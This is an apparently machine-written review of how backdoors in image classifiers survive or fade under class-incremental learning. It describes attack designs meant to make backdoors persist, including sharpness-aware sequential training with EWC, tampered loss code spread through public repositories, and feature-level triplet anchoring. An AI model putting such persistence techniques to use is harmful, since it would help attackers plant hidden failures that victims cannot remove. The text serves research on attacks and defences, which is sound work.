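# Backdoor attacks that survive class-incremental learning: what existing approaches assume and where they break down

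## What does it mean for a backdoor to survive class-incremental learning?

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model, here a classifier, which sorts images or other inputs into classes. The model gives a wrong answer when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and works as its owner expects on every other input. Most backdoor research looks at models that are trained once and then used. Many models keep learning afterwards, however, and each further round of training changes the weights that hold the backdoor. In class-incremental learning, this further training keeps adding new classes, and the model must tell all the classes apart, old and new. Whether a backdoor survives depends partly on how networks behave and partly on how survival is defined, and papers that report "persistent" backdoors do not all use the word in the same sense.

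Class-incremental learning is part of continual learning, in which one model is trained on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces this finding to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990). In those early experiments, even a little training on a new dataset made simple networks lose much of what they had learned from the previous one. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so limited capacity does not explain the forgetting. Many companies avoid the problem by retraining from scratch on all their data, which is expensive. Retraining discards the old weights and removes any backdoor unless it is also in the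 training data.

### The classes a model may choose from

Suppose a model first learns to recognise pianos and guitars, and later saxophones and violins. In task-incremental learning (Task-IL), the model receives each test image along with the task it belongs to, and chooses only among that task's classes. Given a picture of a guitar, it chooses between piano and guitar. In class-incremental learning (Class-IL), the model receives only the image and must choose among all four instruments.

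Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BadGCL*, a paper on backdoors in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, express the difference as one of candidate sets. The network $f$ gives every class a logit, a raw score, and the prediction is the class with the highest logit within a set $\Omega$:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \Omega} f(x)_y$$

In Task-IL, $\Omega$ contains the classes in the input's task, whereas in Class-IL it contains every class the model has been trained on so far. The rest of the formula is the same, so one trained network can be evaluated in both settings.

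For an attacker the choice of test can decide everything. Take an invented case in which the trigger should make guitars come out as pianos. The attacker plants it during the first task, the owner then trains the network on saxophones and violins, and afterwards a picture of a guitar with the trigger on it receives these scores:

| Class | Task | Logit | Probability, task known | Probability, task unknown |
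|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano (attacker's class) | 1 | 4.0 | 82% | 25% |
| Guitar (true class) | 1 | 2.5 | 18% | 6% |
| Saxophone | 2 | 5.0 | not a candidate | 68% |
| Violin | 2 | 1.0 | not a candidate | 1% |

The network outputs "piano" when the task is known, so the attack succeeds, but it outputs "saxophone" when the task is unknown. The trigger still makes piano score higher than guitar by the same margin, but saxophone, a class added after the attack, now scores higher than both. A researcher testing this network would therefore report that the backdoor survived under Task-IL but failed under Class-IL. Task-IL does not always favor the attacker. If the attacker wanted violins to be classified as pianos, the attack could not succeed with a known task, because "piano" is not among the candidates for a violin.

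The output layer usually depends on the setting. Networks for Task-IL tend to have a "multi-headed" layer, with a separate group of output units for each task. Networks for Class-IL have a single layer with one unit per class, which either grows as classes arrive or contains all the units from the beginning. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) found little difference in performance between these two options. Which units are active during training matters more, because the softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one over the active units. When a Class-IL network learns saxophones, raising the probability of "saxophone" lowers that of "piano". In Task-IL, the piano unit is inactive at that point and training does not change it, although the shared layers beneath it still change.

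### How learners hold on to old classes

Four families of methods against forgetting recur in the literature on backdoors. One of them penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds to the training loss a term that, in the account of van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, has for each earlier task the form

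$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{*}$ its value at the end of that task, and $F_i$ an estimate of how strongly the network's predictions depended on it. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses a similar penalty but estimates importance while training is still under way.

Distillation protects the network's outputs instead of its weights. Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps a copy of the old model, runs the new task's images through it, and trains the new model to reproduce the probabilities that the copy assigns to the old classes. LwF needs no data from old tasks.

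Replay means training on stored or generated examples of old classes together with the new data. A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) uses stored examples to constrain each training step on new data so that it does not raise the loss on the old examples. iCaRL (incremental classifier and representation learning) mixes stored examples into training, adds distillation, and assigns a test image to the class whose stored examples have average features nearest to the image's own. A trigger has to move an image's features to work against iCaRL, because raising one output score is not enough. EEIL (end-to-end incremental learning) also combines stored examples with distillation but keeps an ordinary output layer.

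Finally, a learner can reserve separate parameters for each task. Some methods switch off a different part of the network for each task. Others add small components, such as prompts (short learned vectors fed into a pre-trained model along with the input). The system must then select the right component. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues point out that this approach, used alone, works only in Task-IL. In Class-IL, the system must first infer the task, which is itself a class-incremental problem.

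These methods differ enormously in how well they cope with Class-IL. The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues ran them on two standard tests. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two, and Split CIFAR-100 divides a hundred classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten. The figures are final accuracy in per cent, averaged over all tasks:

| Method | Split MNIST, Task-IL | Split MNIST, Class-IL | Split CIFAR-100, Task-IL | Split CIFAR-100, Class-IL |
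|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| SI | 99.2 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 8.1 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 25.6 |
| A-GEM | 98.5 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 20.4 |
| iCaRL | not applicable | 92.5 | not applicable | 37.8 |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 49.8 |

A network that recognises only the last two digits scores about 20% on Split MNIST. EWC is therefore close to useless when the task is unknown, though it is nearly perfect when the task is known. A learner that has completely forgotten its old classes is a poor place to test whether a backdoor trigger attached to one of them can last, and its owner would be unlikely to use it.

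### Backdoors and how researchers count them

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the standard example in *BadNets* (2017). They took a network that recognises American traffic signs and added training pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. The network learned this false rule along with the ordinary signs. It then classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on untouched signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a test on clean images would have revealed almost nothing to the owner. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. Fixed patches like this are still a common benchmark. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), a paper on defence, includes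 one among its three test attacks.

The stop-sign attack is a targeted backdoor, meaning it sends triggered inputs to a single class chosen by the attacker. An untargeted backdoor only has to make the network misclassify triggered inputs, as any wrong class. Gu and colleagues also built an untargeted backdoor by giving images with the trigger random incorrect labels, and accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. A network without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of signs with the same stickers correctly. Whether a backdoor is targeted depends on the attacker's aim, not on the labels in the training data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave all its poisoned images the same label but counted any misclassification as success.

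Attacks also differ in how they label the poisoned examples. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls an attack "dirty-label" if it pairs poisoned images with false labels, as with the stop signs, and "clean-label" if every poisoned image keeps a label that looks right to a person. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) starts from a problem with clean-label attacks: if a network can recognise a bird by its ordinary features, it is unlikely to learn to rely on a trigger in the corner of the image. A clean-label attack therefore works only if the poisoned images are hard to classify by those features.

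Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy describe the result. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class or, for an untargeted backdoor, to any wrong class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. In the invented example above, the guitar classified as a saxophone counts as a failure under targeted ASR and a success under untargeted ASR. Untargeted ASR can also include mistakes that the model would have made without a trigger, and a model that has forgotten its old classes makes many such mistakes.

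### What persistence requires

A static attack has to work only once, but in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) require a high attack success rate (ASR) both in the task where the attacker plants the backdoor and after the tasks that follow, with high accuracy on clean data throughout. Keeping the ASR high after later tasks is hard because ordinary training changes the weights. In their trial, three well-known attacks, including BadNets, stopped working after two or three new tasks.

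Li and colleagues add a condition that Guo and colleagues leave open, namely that the attacker has gone. Their formal version allows interference up to some task $s$ and honest training from then on. Writing $A_t$ for the ASR and $U_t$ for the clean accuracy after task $t$, it requires for every later task

$$A_t \ge A_s - \delta_{\text{attack}}, \qquad U_t \ge U_t^{\text{honest}} - \delta_{\text{clean}}$$

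where the two $\delta$ terms are the losses one is prepared to tolerate. The comparison for clean accuracy is with the same learner trained on the same tasks without poison. That is the right baseline, since continual learners lose accuracy on old classes anyway and "normal" cannot mean the accuracy of the first day.

A backdoor therefore persists in the full sense when ASR stays high after later tasks, clean accuracy stays close to that of an honestly trained learner, and the attacker has stopped acting. Backdoor forgetting is the difference $A_s - A_t$, the fall in ASR between the end of the poisoned task and the end of a later one. If ASR drops from 95% to 30%, forgetting is 65 percentage points. Judging persistence requires the ASR itself as well as the forgetting, because a backdoor that works on 20% of inputs at both points has zero forgetting but was weak from the start.

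In an early test of survival, Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads a backdoored network for American traffic signs, apparently the untargeted one with random wrong labels, and retrains it on Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of those with the trigger, a gap of about 13 points. The gap was 2.5 points when the American network had no backdoor. (The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract matches a version in which the attacker had amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger.) The backdoor survived only in part, since the trigger did far less harm than in the American network, even though the user had kept the feature-extraction layers unchanged and replaced only the last ones. The test measured only a loss of accuracy, so it cannot show whether a link between a trigger and one chosen class would last. It also had a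 single change of task and did not require the network to keep recognising American signs, so it only loosely resembles Class-IL.

### What an attack takes for granted

Claims that a backdoor persists are hard to compare without knowing what each attack assumes about the attacker and the victim. The most important assumptions are what the attacker controls, for how many tasks they control it, what they know about future classes, and whether the model receives the task identity at test time.

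| Attack | Attacker controls | Duration | Knowledge of later classes | Task identity at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | A small share of the training data | One task, or several in a distributed version | None | Tests with and without it |
| Guo and colleagues, blind task backdoor | The code that computes the loss | Every task | No access to any training data | Apparently given |
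| Guo and colleagues, latent task backdoor | The training of one task | One task | Access to one task only | Apparently given |
| Li and colleagues | Training and part of the data | The first task | None | Tests with and without it |

The weakest attacker in the table controls only a little of the data. Zhong and colleagues' attacker can add poisoned examples to the task being trained, but cannot see the model or alter the training process. In the blind task backdoor, the attacker has tampered with the loss code, which computes how wrong the model is, and relies on developers copying that code from a public repository. In the latent task backdoor, the attacker controls all the training for one task. The resulting weights then pass to a victim whose own code and data can be free of tampering, much as in the Swedish experiment. Other things being equal, a backdoor that survives is more alarming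 if the attacker only added a few bad images than if the attacker ran the training.

An experiment measures persistence only if the attacker stops interfering before training ends. The altered code of the blind task backdoor runs in every task, so a high ASR after the fifth task need not mean that the backdoor survived any honest training. Li and colleagues make a similar point about CBACL, whose threat model lets the attacker interfere repeatedly across tasks. The choice of which task to poison also matters. With one replay method, Zhong and colleagues found that poisoning the first task brought accuracy on triggered inputs from all later tasks close to zero, whereas poisoning the last task lowered it by only about 30% on inputs from earlier tasks. Only the first-task experiment is relevant to survival, since no training follows the last task.

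Future classes are a difficulty specific to continual learning. An attacker who acts during the piano-and-guitar task cannot know that a saxophone class will later compete with "piano" for the same image. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model and the learning algorithm during the first task, but knows nothing about later data or labels. An attacker who can guess the later classes can simulate the victim's later training on a surrogate model that they train themselves, and choose a trigger that survives the simulation. Experiments on such an attack need to measure how much it depends on a good guess.

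Papers do not always state plainly whether the model receives the task identity at test time. Guo and colleagues describe their experiments as "task-based" continual learning, which only means that training data arrive task by task. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues warn that people confuse this term with task-incremental learning (Task-IL). Guo and colleagues report about 100% accuracy for EWC on Split MNIST, where the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues found 99% in Task-IL and 21% in Class-IL. Guo and colleagues also attack context-dependent gating, a method that cannot run without the task identity. Their success rates for the latent task backdoor, mostly above 90%, are therefore almost certainly Task-IL results. As the invented guitar example shows, such rates may not carry over to Class-IL, where every class is a candidate.

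## Why does an ordinary backdoor fade when new classes are learned?

A backdoor can stop working in a class-incremental learner for two reasons. Further training changes the weights that tie the trigger to the attacker's class, which researchers call parameter drift. A new class can also outscore the attacker's class on a triggered input, as "saxophone" did in the earlier example, even if no old weights have changed. This competition from new logits matters only in Class-IL, while drift can undo a backdoor in any network that keeps training.

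Guo and colleagues clearly documented ordinary backdoors fading. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. They compared three attacks that were not designed to survive later tasks: BadNets, a dynamic attack that varies its trigger with the input, and a clean-label attack with a barely visible pattern. When the learner used LwF, the average ASR was 75% for BadNets, 74% for the dynamic attack and 73% for the clean-label attack. Their own two attacks averaged 92% and 90%.

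An average ASR of 75% over five tasks could come from 75% after every task, or from 95%, 95%, 95%, 90% and then 0%, when the backdoor has failed completely. The ASR after the last task is therefore a better measure of persistence than the mean. Guo and colleagues report that the success of the three ordinary attacks fell significantly as the model learned more tasks, so the averages make these attacks look more durable than they were.

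Grad-CAM maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the network's output, indicate when each backdoor failed. At first the highlighted area lay on the trigger in the bottom right corner, and later it moved to the dog's face in the middle of the picture. This happened at task 2 for the clean-label attack, task 3 for BadNets and task 4 for the dynamic trigger. The learner used deep generative replay (DGR), which trains on artificial examples of old classes, so these task numbers are not comparable with the LwF averages. The maps are also only examples made from pictures of a dog, so the task numbers may not be typical of how long each backdoor lasts.

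When the attacks failed, the model's output changed from "cat", the attacker's class, back to "dog", the true class, rather than to a new class. The model was apparently given the task identity in these experiments, so new classes could not have competed anyway. Drift is therefore the likely explanation.

### Drift and the shape of the loss

Let $L_b(\theta)$ be the backdoor loss, which is high when a network with weights $\theta$ fails to assign triggered inputs to the attacker's class. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at the end of the poisoned task and $\Delta$ the change in them since. If the change is small, then

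$$L_b(\theta^*+\Delta) \approx L_b(\theta^*) + g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

The term $L_b(\theta^*)$ is the backdoor loss after poisoned training, which is close to zero if the attack worked. In the next term, $g$ is the slope of this loss at $\theta^*$. Poisoned training reduces the loss on clean and triggered images together, so $g$ need not be zero, but it is small when the network confidently assigns nearly all triggered images to the attacker's class. In the last term, the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the backdoor loss and describes its curvature, or how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from $\theta^*$ in each direction.

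An invented example with a single weight shows how much curvature matters. Two networks start with the same backdoor loss of 0.05, meaning that each gives the attacker's class a 95% probability on a typical triggered image. Later training moves the weight by 0.5 in both.

| | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature $h$ | 20 | 2 |
| Loss added, $\tfrac{1}{2}h(0.5)^2$ | 2.50 | 0.25 |
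| Loss afterwards | 2.55 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the attacker's class, $e^{-\text{loss}}$ | 8% | 74% |

The same change adds ten times as much loss in the sharp minimum, which ruins the attack. A flat minimum only delays this failure, however. The added loss grows with the square of the change, so a weight in the flat minimum has to move about 3.2 times as far to add the same loss, and a long series of tasks may well move it that far. By then the approximation may no longer hold, because it is accurate only near $\theta^*$.

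In a real network, the direction of a weight change matters as well as its size. A large change is harmless to the backdoor if it runs in directions where the backdoor loss is flat. Guo and colleagues measured how far the weights of a small network moved between consecutive tasks of Split MNIST and found an average variation of 3.93 for EWC and 9.52 for A-GEM. If the backdoor loss rose equally fast in the directions both learners moved, A-GEM's drift would do almost six times the damage, because damage grows with the square of the distance. But the largest changes were in the third hidden layer under EWC, the second under A-GEM and the first under LwF. Total drift is therefore a poor guide to whether a given backdoor will fade, and the Latent Task Backdoor depends on finding weights that hardly move.

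When drift harms the old classes, replay or a penalty on weight changes counteracts it. The owner's training objective does not include the backdoor loss, so that loss can rise uncorrected unless the protection for old classes happens to cover the trigger too.

### Fine-tuning as forgetting

Research on fine-tuning as a defence arrived at much the same picture. Pham, Ta and colleagues, in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024), treated the removal of a backdoor by fine-tuning as a case of catastrophic forgetting. In their experiments the victim receives a finished network and trains it further on a small set of clean images from the same classes. They then followed the straight line from the backdoored weights $\theta_B$ to the fine-tuned weights $\theta_F$:

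$$\theta(a) = (1-a)\,\theta_B + a\,\theta_F, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

Along this line, accuracy on clean images stayed level, while the backdoor loss climbed and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. The clean task therefore has a wide region of good weights, and the ordinary backdoor works in only part of it. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that barely change the clean loss but sharply raise the backdoor loss.

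Larger fine-tuning steps weakened the backdoor more, as one would expect from drift. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.6% to 14%, and to 2% when the step size was doubled. On German traffic signs, the ASR was still 93% after fine-tuning with the smaller steps but fell to 3% with the larger ones. A backdoor can therefore look durable only because the victim used a small step size.

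Pham and colleagues used this analysis to build an attack called sequential backdoor learning, which assumes the attacker controls all of the original training. The attacker first trains on clean and poisoned images with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The attacker then imitates the victim's fine-tuning on clean images, while a continual-learning method such as EWC keeps the network in the backdoored region. EWC suits this because its importance values $F_i$ approximate the diagonal entries of $H$, according to the appendix to *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. Its penalty is therefore roughly the curvature term of the expansion above without the interactions between weights, and here it is computed from data that include poisoned images.

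They also tested the two ingredients separately. The table gives the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 after four kinds of fine-tuning. NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes one copy of the network and uses it to teach another. FT-SAM is fine-tuning with SAM, this time by the defender.

| Attacker's training | Smaller steps | Larger steps | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
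| Conventional with SAM | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Sequential with EWC, without SAM | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Sequential with EWC and SAM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Seeking flat minima did almost nothing to protect the backdoor against ordinary fine-tuning unless the attacker also imitated the fine-tuning, and imitation alone failed against FT-SAM. Pham and colleagues found that gradients early in fine-tuning were much smaller for the sequentially trained network. So flatness, meaning a smaller $H$, probably explains only part of the benefit, and part comes from a smaller $\Delta$, because smaller gradients move the weights less.

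That part may be lost in class-incremental learning. The victim's images in these experiments belong to classes that the network already recognises well, so there is little error to correct. A new class starts with a large error, so the first gradients are likely to be large however carefully the attacker prepared the network. Even without new classes, the protection was incomplete on harder images. On ten classes of ImageNet, which has more varied photographs, the larger steps reduced the ASR of sequentially trained BadNets from 100% to 77%.

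### When a new class outscores the target

The backdoor can still fail if the owner freezes every old weight, which prevents drift. In another invented example with musical instruments, the trigger adds 5.0 to the logit of "piano", and a guitar's shape gives "guitar" a logit of 3.0. The owner adds a violin class by training one new output unit on top of the frozen network.

| Triggered picture | Piano (attacker's class) | Guitar | Violin | Output |
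|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar, before the violin class | 5.0 | 3.0 | none | Piano |
| Guitar, new unit trained on violins only | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | Violin |
| Guitar, new unit trained with replayed guitars | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Piano |
| Violin, new unit trained with replayed guitars | 5.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 | Violin |

The second row shows the failure most clearly. Violins look like guitars, so a unit trained only on violins scores both highly. The poisoned images trained the network to put "piano" above "guitar" but not above "violin", and the owner's violin pictures contain no triggers, so training on them can't teach the network to do that either.

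This learner is also useless to its owner, because a guitar without the trigger scores 6.0 for "violin" and 3.0 for "guitar". Replaying old guitars corrects that mistake by lowering the violin score on anything that looks like a guitar, which also restores the backdoor, as the third row shows. The attacker still cannot get a violin classified as a piano in the last row, because the poisoned training never had to raise the piano score above the violin score. Whether an attack appears to survive Class-IL can therefore depend on whether the researcher puts the trigger on pictures of old classes, new classes or both.

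The ASR can also fall as more new classes are added, even if nothing in the old network changes. Suppose the attacker's class always has a logit of 6.0 on triggered images and beats every old class, while each new class's logit varies across images independently of the others, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. A single new class then exceeds 6.0 on about 2.3% of the images. The ASR falls from 100% to 96% after two new classes, 83% after eight, 66% after eighteen and 13% after ninety. In practice, similar classes tend to score high on the same images, so the fall would probably be slower.

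A researcher could separate drift from competition by evaluating the same trained network twice. Let $A_t^{\text{old}}$ be the ASR after a later task $t$ when the network may choose only among the classes it knew at the end of the poisoned task $s$. Backdoor forgetting, $A_s - A_t$, then splits into two parts:

$$A_s - A_t = (A_s - A_t^{\text{old}}) + (A_t^{\text{old}} - A_t)$$

If the three rates were 98%, 80% and 35%, the old classes alone would account for 18 points of the loss and the new logits for the other 45. Calculating this split requires no further training. Guo and colleagues do not report it, and Pham and colleagues had no new classes to measure, so neither study shows how much competition contributes.

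### Removed or only silenced

A backdoor is still in the network when a new class scores higher than the backdoor's target, and an ordinary repair can restore the attack. In the case shown in the second row of the table, the owner might notice that clean guitars are classified as violins and correct this by lowering every violin score by 3.5. Clean guitars would then be classified correctly, with 3.0 for "guitar" against 2.5 for "violin". But triggered guitars would again be classified as pianos, with 5.0 for "piano" against 2.5 for "violin".

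Drift is harder to judge because it does change the weights that hold the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines full removal for a network that learns the clean task, then the backdoor, then an unlearning task meant to erase the backdoor. Unlearning is complete if the final network gives the same outputs as the clean network did, on both clean and triggered inputs. This is much stricter than a low ASR, since a network can stop choosing the attacker's class while the trigger still changes its outputs.

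To find out what unlearning must do, they assume that outputs change linearly with the weights, as they nearly do in extremely wide networks. If $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$ are the weights after the three tasks, and $\nabla f_0(x)$ is the gradient of the output for input $x$ at the start of training, the difference between the final and the clean network is

$$f_u(x) - f_c(x) = \nabla f_0(x)\cdot\big[(\theta_u-\theta_b) + (\theta_b-\theta_c)\big]$$

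The second bracket is the change that planted the backdoor. On triggered inputs, the difference vanishes if unlearning makes exactly the opposite change, $\theta_u-\theta_b = -(\theta_b-\theta_c)$. On clean inputs, it vanishes if both changes are orthogonal to the gradients there, so that neither affects clean outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore require the unlearning task to be parallel and opposed to the backdoor task and orthogonal to the clean one. They call this condition necessary, but exact reversal is only sufficient, because a leftover change that does not affect the outputs on triggered inputs would do no harm.

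Nothing about learning a new class ensures that these conditions are met. Suppose a network has two weights, the first affecting only clean outputs and the second only the response to the trigger. Planting the backdoor raised the second weight by 3, so complete unlearning would change the weights by $(0,-3)$. If learning to recognize violins changes them by $(4,-1)$ instead, two-thirds of the response to the trigger remains, and the clean outputs shift considerably. The remaining response may be too weak to determine the output, in which case the ASR would be low even though part of the backdoor remained.

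The idea that the clean and backdoor tasks are nearly orthogonal comes from Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose work Zhu and colleagues summarise. Zhang and colleagues described how a network trained on poisoned data learns the backdoor within a few passes through the data, then slowly learns the clean task. They observed that the gradients of the two tasks tend to be orthogonal. They also considered linearity, which is roughly how closely a straight-line function describes the network's response to the trigger. Existing defences did worst against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity, because the features that carry the backdoor are then hard to separate from those the clean task needs.

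Strict orthogonality would imply that clean training leaves a backdoor intact. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Pham and colleagues, where the ASR of a conventional backdoor fell to 2% after fine-tuning on clean images only. Zhu and colleagues taught a network the BadNets backdoor first and the clean task afterwards, and the ASR stayed stable throughout the second phase. But they kept 1% of the poisoned images in that phase, apparently about 50, as a form of replay, so their result shows only that a backdoor can survive clean training with a little reinforcement.

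A reactivation test checks whether a backdoor has really gone. Zhu and colleagues took networks that various defences had cleaned and briefly retrained them with a few poisoned images. One defence, shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), had reduced the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 3%, and the retraining brought it back to 97%. Over ten attacks, the average ASR for SAU rose from 11% to 78%. The same retraining had little effect on networks that had never had a backdoor. This comparison matters because any network will learn a new backdoor from enough poisoned data. For the method that Zhu and colleagues derived from their conditions, the average ASR was only 4% before retraining and 12% after it. Even when the defender knew the real trigger and trained on triggered images with correct labels, the average after retraining was 10%, mostly because one attack, which imitates reflections in glass,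 returned to 71%.

A cleaned network's activations do not reliably show whether retraining will bring the backdoor back. Zhu and colleagues also compared the activations of cleaned networks with those of backdoored and clean ones, on a scale where values near zero indicate that little of the backdoor remains. For BadNets, SAU and their own method scored almost the same, at 0.17 and 0.15. Yet retraining brought the ASR to 97% after SAU and only 4% after their method.

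All of these networks had been deliberately cleaned rather than simply trained on new classes, so the results show only that a backdoor can be easy to revive even when ASR is low. A comparable test in Class-IL would give the same few poisoned images to a learner whose backdoor has faded and to one that was trained on the same tasks but never poisoned. If the first learner picks up the backdoor faster, forgetting had only suppressed it.

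## Does a backdoor last if the attacker poisons one task after another?

An attacker who still has access can re-inject a backdoor that further training has worn away. Even a backdoor that vanished completely after every task would have a high attack success rate (ASR) if the attacker restored it just before each test. Several well-known attacks on continual learners poison every task, or only the last one, so their success rates mostly measure how well a fresh backdoor works.

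### False memories

Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, drew on the psychological finding that misleading information after an event can distort a person's memory of it. To make a network get an old task wrong, their attacker adds a few images to the training data of a later task, each with a false label and a frame too faint for people to notice. The attacker can add data but doesn't know the network's weights. Umer and Polikar had previously poisoned every task except the one under attack, but in 2022 they poisoned only the last task, with false examples amounting to 1% of its data.

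One of their Class-IL experiments used Split MNIST, where the first task contains the digits 0 and 1 and the last contains 8 and 9. The learner used DGR, which replays artificial examples of old classes. During the final task, the attacker added images from the first task with a frame around them and the label "0". Accuracy on the first task, tested with the frame, was 43%, compared with 84% for a learner without the attack. With a version of DGR that adds distillation, it was 44% instead of 95%. Accuracy on the other four tasks, tested without the frame, changed by at most two percentage points.

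The attack probably worked almost every time, even though the network scored 43%. Apparently only the 1s carried the frame in this test, since the 0s already belonged to the attacker's class. The MNIST test set has 980 images of 0 and 1,135 of 1, so a network that got every 0 right and every framed 1 wrong would score 46%.

Umer and Polikar call the effect deliberate forgetting. A network that had forgotten the digit 1 would also fail on images of it without the frame, but the first-task accuracy they report after the attack does not cover such images. Forgetting is still an unlikely explanation, because DGR kept replaying ordinary images of the digit 1 throughout the last task. The result is best understood as a new backdoor aimed at old classes. It does not show that a backdoor can last, because no training followed the poisoning. Their earlier design has the same limitation, because it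 also poisoned the final task.

### Altered loss code in every task

The blind task backdoor of Guo and colleagues renews itself automatically, because the altered loss code runs in every task. The code creates triggered images during training and adds their loss to the ordinary one:

$$\ell = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{triggered}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on ordinary images with their true labels, $L_{\text{triggered}}$ is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attack. Training with the unaltered code reduces only $L_{\text{clean}}$. With the altered code, any drift that weakens the trigger raises the total loss, so the next training steps strengthen the trigger again.

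The code also limits how much each new task may disturb the earlier ones. If $\ell_j$ is the combined loss on an earlier task $j$ before the new training and $\tilde{\ell}_j$ the loss afterwards, the attack aims for

$$\tilde{\ell}_j \le \ell_j + \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. Methods against forgetting protect old classes in much the same way, but here the protection extends to the trigger.

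Guo and colleagues tested the attack on two network designs, three datasets and six continual learners. The ASR was between 85% and 99% in all 36 combinations, even where the learner had failed. With DGR on a ten-task version of MNIST, the ASR was 93% although the network classified only 20% of clean images correctly, compared with 22% without the attack.

These experiments show that a victim's own training can maintain a backdoor for as long as the altered code runs. Guo and colleagues say the attack is inapplicable if the training code has not been altered. Survival could be tested directly by replacing the altered code with a clean copy halfway through the sequence and tracking the ASR from there. For a rough comparison, their latent task backdoor did almost as well as the blind version in the earlier LwF test, even though the attacker controlled only one task. Renewing the backdoor in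 every task therefore apparently added little, at least in that setting, which was probably Task-IL.

### CBACL

Gao and Liu presented CBACL, a "controllable backdoor attack in continual learning", in *Neural Networks* in 2025. Li and colleagues say it is more flexible than earlier attacks, under the threat model with repeated access.

According to *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, CBACL works on the network's features, the internal description of an image from which the output layer computes its scores. It uses a triplet loss, which compares distances between three feature vectors:

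$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big)$$

The loss is zero once $p$ is closer to the anchor $a$ than $n$ is, by at least the margin $m$. In CBACL, the anchor presumably stands for the attacker's class, $p$ for a triggered image and $n$ for an image of another class. Training then packs the triggered images into a tight region near the anchor. The backdoor should therefore depend less on any single output score, which may help when new classes change the output layer. Besides supplying false examples, the attacker has to influence the loss during training.

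The same paper reports results for CBACL and BadNets against ordinary learners on Class-IL benchmarks. The attacker poisoned 5% of the images in every task, including the last. DER, DER++ and ER-ACE replay stored examples, and GEM works much like A-GEM. The table gives the ASR in per cent after the last task, averaged over all tasks. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Learner | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-10, CBACL | CIFAR-100, BadNets | CIFAR-100, CBACL | Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | Tiny-ImageNet, CBACL |
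|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 13 | 34 | 45 | 46 | 28 | 51 |
| DER++ | 34 | 34 | 41 | 41 | 22 | 44 |
| ER-ACE | 52 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GEM | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A-GEM | 14 | 14 | 45 | 43 | 47 | 47 |

Neither attack did better than 52%, even with fresh poison in every task, so repeated access does not guarantee a strong backdoor in Class-IL. BadNets, which is not designed to persist through later tasks, came within two points of CBACL in ten of the fifteen comparisons. One would expect this if CBACL's success came mostly from the renewed poison and only a little from anchoring features.

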